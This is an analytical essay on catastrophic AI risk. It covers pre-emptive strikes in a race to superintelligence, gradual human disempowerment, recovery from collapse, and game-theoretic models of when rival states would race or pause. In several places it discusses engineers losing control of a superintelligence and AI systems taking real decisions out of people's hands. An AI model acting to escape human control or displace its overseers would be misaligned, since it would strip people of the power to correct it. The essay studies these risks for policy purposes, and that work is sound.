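### Striking before superintelligence exists

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence could cause a war before anyone succeeds. Nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. If a superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that expected this would have to act before the system was working, because it could do nothing afterward.

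The rival could launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the other side would also prefer to avoid an all-out war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, since a government may expect a milder response to a conventional strike. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first would not rule out a conventional strike.

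They consider three conditions under which a country could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all three.

1. *The rival has not realised what superintelligence could do.* In that case the rival is not racing, and the country has lost its own reason to race.
2. *The country keeps its progress secret.* The project would use enormous amounts of electricity and equipment, and rivals could watch its suppliers and its researchers. Spies obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project.
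3. *The rival thinks it may win the race itself.* It would then have less reason to attack, but only in a very close race, with both sides putting almost everything into speed. The leader would have no time to spare for safety.

The third condition is the most realistic, and it reduces the risk of war by raising the risk of losing control. Better security involves a similar tradeoff. A rival that can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can keep up and has less need to attack. But if the leader secures the weights, a strike may be the rival's only remaining option. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma partly because of this danger.

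A simple calculation shows what a rival would have to believe before it attacked. Suppose its government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other side's project will end its independence. It puts the chance that a limited strike leads to nuclear war at 10 percent, and otherwise gives the strike an even chance of stopping the project. It regards nuclear war and the loss of independence as equally bad. If it waits, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If it strikes, the chance is

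0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.28,

so it strikes. Now suppose it thinks the project has only a 10 percent chance of ending its independence. Waiting carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and striking carries 14.5 percent, so it waits.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how firmly governments believe that superintelligence would give its owner a sudden and decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved gradually, other countries would probably keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive lead. A government might also doubt that any AI could find every missile submarine, or it might threaten sabotage without carrying it out. As evidence that states would fight, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The result is suggestive, but the players may have been more willing to fight than real governments because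 their own cities were not at risk.

A successful strike on a country's data centres would not by itself cause a societal collapse. The country would still have farms and hospitals, and it could rebuild its computing over several years. If the strike destroyed chip factories, carmakers and phone companies everywhere would suffer. A limited war could leave the attacker better off at its victim's expense if the victim chose not to retaliate.

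In a war, retaliation could turn one country's catastrophe into a shared one. If the war became nuclear, both sides would lose cities, and neutral countries would lose the food, fuel and medicine they import from the warring countries. Countries far from the fighting that can feed themselves would have the best chance of escaping the catastrophe. Recovery elsewhere would then depend mostly on how much those countries could spare.

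### Losing influence by degrees

People could also lose control of their societies without a breakdown or a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions have to look after people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason explains much of why institutions serve people, and that we hardly notice it because it has always been present. If AI could do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer have this reason to look after people.

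Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would stop training for jobs that seemed likely to disappear, which would give employers even more reason to use AI.

Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. Suppose their share fell to 10 percent. If the economy stayed the same size, total wages would fall to a sixth of their former level. If it became six times larger, total wages would not change, but workers would have far less say over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this second case *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs. That could happen even in a rich economy, if businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy.

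The state could change in a similar way. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their people more easily than most. An automated police force or army might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human officers and soldiers can refuse.

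A less familiar argument is that AI could remove a limit on how harmful cultural beliefs can become. Until now, a belief that destroyed its followers died out with them. If AI systems could pass beliefs on by themselves, such a belief could outlast the people who held it.

A healthy government might repair a damaged economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these payments would give the government power over the people who lived on them. The companies could also spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

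Relative disempowerment differs from Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, although both are slow. In the 2040 she imagines, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. A society in that condition is close to breaking down. Relative disempowerment might involve no societal collapse, since GDP could rise and crime could fall while people lost the power to change anything. If it were permanent, it could still be an existential catastrophe.

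Extinction would require people to lose resources in absolute terms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the early part of that path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive.

The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is from losing work to losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians are careful not to offend them. Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil income. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. These examples do not settle the matter, because there has not yet been a democracy that needed hardly anyone's labour.

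*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their power. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh than for Kulveit and colleagues. AI companies need reliable electricity, complicated supply chains and customers with money, and a collapsing society would struggle to provide them, so the decline might slow the technology causing it. In a prosperous economy that no longer needed people, nothing would interrupt AI's progress.

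So far there is good evidence only for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues report that AI could affect the tasks in about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, but national studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations but held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations.

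There are also signs that people lose skills they hand over to AI. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. A hospital that noticed this could make its doctors practise unaided. Bengio and colleagues think such effects could add up across the economy and politics and cause a wider crisis, but they call this "highly speculative" and note that researchers have no good way to measure it.

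People who live on their wages and own little would suffer first, while shareholders in AI companies and governments that wanted less trouble from their citizens would gain. At this stage, the winners would have no selfish reason to stop the process. The loss would be shared only if AI systems eventually took real decisions out of the winners' hands too. By then, Kulveit and colleagues think, it would be practically irreversible, because strikes and protests would no longer disrupt much.

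### Adaptation and defence

Societies have survived many shocks, and some have emerged better organised. Homer-Dixon and colleagues take this objection seriously. They describe the present century as a race between the severity of the world's problems and people's ability to solve them, and they do not claim to know the outcome. They add that societies often waste the chance to reform after a crisis. In their view, many of the stresses behind the 2008 crisis, including weak financial regulation, remained in 2015.

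AI can also help defenders. It can search software for flaws so that engineers can fix them before anyone exploits them, and it may help rewrite old, insecure programs that nobody has had time to replace. Bengio and colleagues mention a Google system called Big Sleep, which reportedly foiled an attempt in 2025 to exploit a software flaw. AI could also speed up the search for vaccines and detect outbreaks earlier.

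However, attackers can use the same tools. A program that finds software flaws for a hospital's engineers will also find them for a blackmailer, and the hospital may take months to install a repair that the blackmailer can get around in an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall, although one study they cite suggests that attackers already have it in biology. They also found little evidence of how well most protective measures would work against AI-related harms. Good defensive tools are therefore worth buying and testing, but having them is a poor reason to assume that essential services are safe.

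These chains of events rest more on scenarios than on data. The case for cascades is the strongest because financial crises and blackouts have spread before, though never to the point of worldwide collapse. The case for war relies on what rational governments would do if they held certain beliefs about a machine that does not exist. The case for gradual disempowerment relies on comparisons with oil states and on the logic of competition. A detailed scenario such as Kasirzadeh's can show how dangers might combine, but each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely while making it easier to imagine.

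### Recovery from collapse

The long-run harm from a collapse depends on whether people could rebuild. Homer-Dixon and colleagues give a reason to be less confident than Bostrom that they could. Most past crises left large parts of the world unharmed, and those regions could send money, materials and expertise to the rest. In a tightly connected world, a serious crisis is more likely to hit everyone at once and leave few places able to help. Connections can also speed up repairs, but only if some places can still help, as when a neighbouring grid supplies power after a storm.

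This makes rebuilding slower and harder, but not necessarily impossible. A collapse, unlike extinction, would leave survivors, who would still have land, books and a good deal of usable metal and machinery.

Collapse and extinction call for different spending. Suppose a collapse would halve a country's output for the ten years it took to recover. The country would lose five years' worth of output. If stores of food and spare parts cut the recovery to four years, it would lose only two. With a 10 percent chance of collapse, those stores would reduce the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.2 years' output. Cutting the chance of collapse from 10 to 4 percent, without the stores, would reduce it by the same amount. Only prevention helps against extinction, because there would be no recovery to speed up.

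Bengio and colleagues give examples of measures that would help after an attack, including offline copies of important data, stockpiles of vaccines and computer networks that operators can split up to contain an infection. A country can adopt most of these on its own and benefit whatever its rivals do. A government worried mainly about collapse can therefore do a lot to protect itself, and the safer it becomes, the less it needs an agreement with others. These measures cannot protect it from a superintelligence built abroad that threatens everyone.

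Stockpiles would also do little against gradual disempowerment, which might not cause any shortages. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI systems and how many major corporate decisions those systems make. These figures could warn a country that its people were losing influence, but the warning would have to come early enough for voters to act while their votes still counted.

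## When shared ruin makes restraint rational for rivals

People who want the United States to build superintelligence before China usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a state which believes them should want nobody to race.

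Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. For that to be true, the system would have to overcome nuclear deterrents and improve too fast for anyone to catch up. Those same properties make it dangerous to its owner. Rivals would have a reason to attack before it was working. If engineers lost control of it, a system that could defeat any superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Rapid improvement would make losing control more likely, because methods that restrained one version might fail on a far more capable one soon afterwards. Racing would also pull researchers away from work on control.

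Winning the race could lead to a coup at home, even though advocates of racing often say they want to protect liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman add that a system compatible with democracy would have to refuse unconstitutional orders, and that designing one would take time and public debate, which a secret, rushed project would lack.

A state has to get past all three dangers to win in any sense worth having. Suppose a country that races alone has an 80 percent chance of avoiding war, a 90 percent chance of keeping control and a 70 percent chance of remaining a democracy. Its chance of a real victory is

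0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

If its government values the present situation at 0.7 of a victory and any failure at zero, it prefers restraint as long as its rival also holds back. But a president who would enjoy ruling without checks doesn't count the end of democracy as a failure. For that president, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, slightly more than the 0.7 for restraint. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the weakest point in the argument, which is that a leader may not count the end of democracy as a loss.

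The argument also applies only to people who accept its premises. Someone who wants faster AI for economic growth, and expects no sudden military advantage, can agree with all of it and still pursue faster AI. Katzke and Futerman don't object to that position, since they distinguish a general lead in technology from a race to superintelligence.

### How much trust a trust dilemma needs

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Holding back is better when p exceeds one ninth, so a state could rationally hold back even if it thought its rival was 85 percent likely to race.

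This is why they think an agreement could survive with quite imperfect checks on compliance. But the result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10, which is only an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3, a state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival would also show restraint.

The model that Abraham and colleagues built for the research organisation RAND makes it possible to calculate the value of restraint instead of assuming it. In the earlier example, coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a 25 percent chance of coming first. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

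| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to baseline** | 6 | 4 − C |
| **Accelerates** | 8 − C | 6 − C |

The 6 in the top left is the average payoff from an even chance of 10 or 2. A country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of getting 10, which raises its average to 8, but both countries then lose C. As before, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once C exceeds 2.

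Passing that threshold may change very little, though. The payoffs imply that a country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least

temptation ÷ C,

where the temptation is the 2 points it could gain by accelerating alone, before paying C. When C is 2.1, the country needs to be 95 percent sure of its rival. When C is 3 it needs to be 67 percent sure, and when C is 10 only 20 percent. Two governments that have just come to fear catastrophe slightly more than they want to win are technically in a trust dilemma, but they will almost certainly still race.

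C is a guaranteed loss in this model, so it is best read as an average loss, weighted by probability. A 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 20 gives a C of 3.

Some of the other assumptions favour restraint, such as that the baseline pace carries no catastrophic cost and that both countries judge the risks alike. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country might be able to push more of the risk onto others, which would lower its own C. But they also suggest that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than building the most advanced models. If coming second were worth 9 instead of 2, the temptation would fall from 2 to 0.25, and even a small shared cost would outweigh it.

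Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a bleaker position, a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each end up sabotaging the other. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

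### Pausing and racing between equals

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would choose to pause work on superintelligence. Each of two states either races, with a probability q = 0.85 that its system is safe, or pauses to make its system completely safe (q = 1). As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth nothing, and C measures how much worse catastrophe is than total defeat.

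Two further quantities determine who wins. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. The uncertainty, σ, sets how far luck can outweigh that head start. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal states each have a 50 percent chance. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − q) ÷ σ. With a σ of 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about four and a half times. An equal state that races alone therefore wins 82 percent of the time.

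The table, calculated from these figures, shows one state's chances when the two states are equal. In the remaining cases, that state loses safely.

| | Safe win | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races, rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses, rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose that both states have paused, W is 1, and one of them considers racing. Racing would raise its chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points, a ratio of about 1.59. If the state considers the harm from catastrophe to be more than 1.59 times the value of a safe victory, it expects to be worse off racing, and the joint pause is stable.

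Now suppose the rival is already racing. A state that pauses alone lowers its chance of a safe victory by 24.3 percentage points but lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7, because the rival will probably win anyway and may lose control of what it has built. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is at least 8.86 (calculated from unrounded figures), which is more than five times the value needed for a state to keep a pause that its rival is also keeping.

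The general conditions are

joint pause: C ≥ W ÷ (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1

pause alone: C ≥ qW ÷ (1 − q) × (e^B − 1) × r − 1,

where r is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If W falls to 0.7, there is less to gain by coming first, and the two thresholds drop to 0.81 and 5.91.

Between the two thresholds, equal states face a trust dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call *Trust*. Below the lower threshold, in *Preemption*, both states race. Above the upper threshold, in *Safe Harmony*, both pause regardless of what each expects the other to do.

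The confidence a state needs before pausing varies greatly within Trust. When W is 1, a state with a C of 2 should pause only if it is about 79 percent sure that its rival will. At a C of 3 it needs to be 48 percent sure, and at a C of 5 only 20 percent.

### When one state is ahead

Unequal states can reach a fourth situation, *Subversion*, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The table applies the same formulas to leads of different sizes, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

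| Leader's head start (Δ) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance if both choose alike | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Laggard will keep a joint pause if C is at least | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| Leader will pause against a racing laggard if C is at least | 8.86 | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| Result when C is 2 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |

A head start gives the leader less reason to hurry and the laggard more. When the gap is 0.1 and C is 2, the leader would prefer a joint pause but races because it knows the laggard would break one. When the gap is 0.2, the leader is so likely to win that it stays careful even while the laggard cuts corners.

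Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that the temptation to sprint is strongest when one state has a small lead, rather than when the states are neck and neck, as the paper says. Preemption extends up to a C of 1.59 between exact equals, but up to about 3.1 when the leader's head start is around 0.13. This range shrinks as the lead grows further. If this is right, two level rivals might be able to agree on a pause that one of them would refuse after falling a little behind.

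More uncertainty makes pausing easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing alone raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival to only 68 percent, and the two thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16. In this model, σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it. A government that doubted whether superintelligence was possible might pause for reasons the equations leave out, such as the project's cost.

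Two of the four situations, Trust and Subversion, are new. They have no counterpart in an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Roussel and colleagues obtain them by letting catastrophe be worse than defeat and by having states choose between pausing and racing instead of choosing a level of caution on a sliding scale.

### What the pause leaves out

In what Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium, states still race, but carefully, until one of them owns a perfectly safe superintelligence. When W is 1, two equal states that both pause each still face a 50 percent chance of total defeat. A permanent ban would leave both countries roughly as they are, which many governments would prefer to a 50 percent chance of losing their independence. The thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86 therefore do not apply to a permanent ban.

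The result also depends on assuming that a paused project carries no risk. If it still had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and racing gave the same speed advantage as before, a state that broke the joint pause would add less risk than under the original assumption. The pause would then be stable only if C were at least 2.7, up from 1.59. The case for pausing therefore depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk, which nobody can yet say.

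The 15 percent risk from racing is also an assumption. Changing it has odd effects, because the same figure determines both how dangerous and how fast racing is.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Joint pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing alone is rational if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

It makes sense that states would find a joint pause easier to keep when racing is more dangerous. But a government that learned its rival was taking a 30 percent risk would also become much less willing to pause alone, because in this model a rival that takes more risk moves faster, leaving the careful state almost no chance of winning. Real shortcuts may not link risk to speed in this way, since a company that skips a month of safety tests gains a month whether or not the tests would have found a serious fault.

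The states also choose only once, and both know the payoffs and the size of the gap, which real governments have to guess. Suppose two equal states both have a C of 3, which puts them in Trust, but each believes the other's C is only 1. Each races because it expects the other to, although both would have kept a pause. Better information about what the rival fears could prevent this without making either state more afraid.

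Roussel and colleagues list several other omissions. A state might keep working but put more effort into safety, rather than either pausing fully or racing. The loser might later build its own superintelligence, which would add a second chance of catastrophe. A president facing an election within four years might prefer a short-term lead to a long-term agreement.

They think that the conditions for a moratorium are limited now but improving, because governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. A poll like this cannot show that C has risen, since people may worry more because they think catastrophe is more likely, which the model represents with q, rather than because they think it would be worse. A rise in either kind of worry makes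 a joint pause more stable, but the two have opposite effects on a state deciding whether to pause alone.

### When a country that stops cannot win

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, responds to an argument by Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety campaigners. Ash pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and deter attack because it can retaliate. On the campaigners' own view, he wrote, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back can't retaliate afterwards. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

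The essay uses simpler payoffs than the papers. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Winning with a controlled system is worth 1, losing to one is worth −1, and losing control is worth −C. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning, but a side that doesn't build can't win.

A side that builds alone therefore expects q − (1 − q) × C, and holding back is better when that is less than 0. This happens when

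1 − q > 1 ÷ (1 + C).

If C is 1, the risk must exceed 50 percent, which is Ash's figure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the risk only has to exceed 10 percent if C is 9, and 1 percent if C is 99. Ash's figure is therefore right for a government that considers extinction no worse than defeat and values victory as much as it fears either.

Katzke and Futerman can reach a different conclusion, even though they also consider conquest as bad as extinction, because the states they describe want security rather than domination. Victory should therefore be worth little more to these states than being left alone. If victory is worth 0.1 and both disasters are worth −1, holding back is better whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent. A state that wanted to rule the world would hold back only at a much higher risk.

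These values of C are not directly comparable with those in Roussel and colleagues' paper, because the essay measures C from the present situation and they measure it from total defeat. With a 15 percent risk, the essay's formula requires a C of at least 5.67, which is 2.33 on their scale. Their own threshold for a joint pause is 1.59. The thresholds differ only because a paused rival in their model still wins 18 percent of the time, which makes cheating less rewarding, whereas in the essay anyone who cheats on an agreement is certain to win.

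One reader of the essay raised two good objections. The first was that an individual leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing, so that winning meant living for centuries instead of dying in a few decades. Such a leader could value winning enough to accept a large risk. The author replied that most government officials aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may be. The second objection was that losing would be less of a disaster if the winner shared most of the loser's values. That would make racing less urgent, but it would not change the risk at which a joint pause becomes stable in the essay's formula, which assumes that a country that breaks the pause always wins.

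Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more broadly that going fast is not clearly good for a country, even on selfish grounds. Developers say they are racing and behave as if they are, but this doesn't show that the prize is worth having.

The models differ most over what a country should do when its rival is already racing.

| Model | What brings catastrophe | Can a restrained country come first? | Best reply to a racing rival |
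|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Either country accelerates | Yes, but less often | Accelerate, however large C is |
| Roussel and colleagues | The winner raced | Yes, but less often | Pause, if C is large enough |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | The winner loses control | No | Build, however large C is |

One country's restraint can prevent a catastrophe only if that country might still win the race and its caution would then reduce the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the careful country might win, but its rival's haste has already done the harm. In the essay, the careful country cannot win. Only Roussel and colleagues allow for both conditions, so only in their work can a state become frightened enough to pause unilaterally.

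The essay's author acknowledged in the comments that this would change if a loser's faulty system could also cause disaster. A country that stayed out would then remove one source of danger even if its rival went ahead. If the risk were high enough, restraint could become the only stable choice.

The essay's assumption is more realistic for a complete halt, since a country that has stopped building superintelligence will not build it first. Roussel and colleagues' figures for pausing alone fit a country that keeps working, but more slowly and safely. Greater fear might persuade a country to slow down on its own, but to stop completely it would also need good reason to believe that its rival had stopped.

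## Whether rivals fear ruin more than defeat

A government can fear catastrophe and still fear its rival more. The case for coordination assumes that every party considers shared ruin worse than defeat. In both the RAND model and Roussel and colleagues' model, the reader chooses how much worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, quantifies how rivals rank ruin against defeat. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses the probability, q, that its AI would work rather than cause a disaster. The team with the highest c − q builds the first powerful AI, so a less capable team can win by cutting safety.

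In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's *enmity*. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that e could exceed 1 but leave that case aside. If e were 1.5, a rival's success would be worth −0.5, so the team would prefer a disaster. The argument for coordination holds only if e is below 1 for every team.

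Enmity can fall even if no one likes a rival any better. Roussel and colleagues measure enmity as e = W ÷ (1 + C). If W is 1, raising C from 0 to 3 lowers e from 1 to 0.25, because defeat seems mild compared with a worse disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety level, q, just over 0.3 below the leader's. If enmity, e, is 0.5 and the leader chooses a q of 0.6, the laggard expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting the leader win and slightly less than 0.3 from overtaking, so it doesn't try. If e is 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success and will overtake whenever it can do so with any safety left. The leader then has to cut its q to 0.3 to stay in front, which raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent.

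The table gives the overall chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

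More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and when there are many teams, the winner is rarely a weak one. If µ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are. A team that knows its rival is close behind also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. This is a problem for proposals that countries inspect each other's AI programmes, because inspections could reveal how close the race is.

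In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace part of the result to the extreme assumption that the team with even the slightest lead is certain to win. When luck also matters, they find that it is often safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. They also consider a race in which the losers' systems can cause disasters. This race is more dangerous because weak teams cut the most corners and each team can rely on the others to be careful.

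### An agreement between states that fear both equally

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", study devices on AI chips that would let countries check or limit how others use them. An appendix asks when two powers would keep an agreement that such devices help to police. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement too and they race. Cheating first does not pay as long as

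value of victory × q × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

With a 10 percent chance of ruin, q is 0.9. If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, the agreement holds as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could detect cheating early enough to keep the chance below this threshold.

But the result depends heavily on how much states want to win. Aarne and Petrie suggest that victory would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if they were mostly content with what they had. At a value of 10, the limit on a cheating state's chance of winning falls to 0.11. Even if its cheating were detected instantly, that state would have about an even chance in the race that followed, so no inspections could make the agreement hold. At even odds, the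 agreement survives only if victory is worth less than about 2.2.

A high enough risk of ruin would deter cheating regardless of the odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/(value of victory), but their inequality gives 1 − 1/(value of victory). If victory is worth 10, the risk has to exceed 90 percent, not 10 percent.

In the appendix, defeat and ruin both score 0. An agreement can therefore hold even between states that fear conquest as much as extinction, because a state that cheats may lose the race it starts. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the equal scores are unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They say that correcting this could make cheating more tempting.

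The effect depends on which score changes. If defeat rises to 0.3 and ruin stays at 0, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.68, because a state that cheats and loses the race is no longer left with nothing. If defeat stays at 0 and ruin drops to −3, the limit rises to 0.96. Both changes place ruin below defeat, but the first weakens the agreement and the second strengthens it. For the agreement to grow stronger, states must therefore not only rank ruin last but also consider it much worse than the peace they already have.

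The same arithmetic applies to joining an agreement. A leading country with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make up the difference.

### Counting a rival's gains

Governments may find it hard to agree on concessions if each judges a bargain by how much the other side gets. Realists in international relations emphasise that states live in *anarchy*, with no authority above them to enforce promises. In the 1980s, other scholars accepted this but argued that international institutions could still help states cooperate. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood the realists' point. On the realist view, a state worries about *relative gains*, meaning that its partner may gain more than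 it does even if the partner keeps every promise.

Suppose each state subtracts a fraction r of its rival's payoff from its own. In the earlier trust dilemma, mutual restraint gives both states 3, and a state that races alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0. Mutual restraint is now worth 3 − 3r to each state, but racing alone is still worth 2. Once r exceeds one third, each state does better by racing even if the other holds back. The trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, although the technology and its dangers have not changed.

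In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Snidal agreed that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but found that they matter much less among several. This is because a state that turns down a good bargain with one rival also gives up a gain on all the others. Robert Powell thought that states worry about relative gains mainly when a rival could use them to threaten force. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange among Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal had assumed away the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

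An AI race between the United States and China is close to the worst case for cooperation by both Snidal's and Powell's reasoning, because it has two main competitors and AI has military uses. Other countries could weaken the concern about relative gains only if they were serious competitors too.

A common danger would not by itself make states stop comparing their losses with their rivals'. Suppose a catastrophe causes each side a loss of C. A state that subtracts a fraction r of its rival's payoff from its own would count its loss as only (1 − r) × C. Because its rival suffers too, the state discounts half the loss when r is 0.5 and all of it when r is 1.

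That last case is absurd for extinction, and realists have a reason to reject it. They think states want to be stronger than their rivals in order to survive, and a state that no longer exists has no position to protect. The case is not absurd for smaller disasters. If a catastrophe halved both economies, each government would still have a rival, and the less damaged one might take some comfort in having lost less.

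### Doubts about the prize

Governments would have less reason to fear defeat if winning the race brought less power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one stuck at level 15, but not one at level 29. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to get far ahead and stay there. Rivals could prevent this by training their own systems on the leader's outputs or by stealing the model. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the AI companies at level 2 or 3, while keeping out a determined state requires about level 5. Rivals could also sabotage data centres. Even a country with much better AI would have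 to manufacture drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly.

A sudden *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could open a wide enough gap, but only a country that kept control of its AI would gain an advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and then revise them.

| One state's payoff | Advocates of racing | After revision |
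|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

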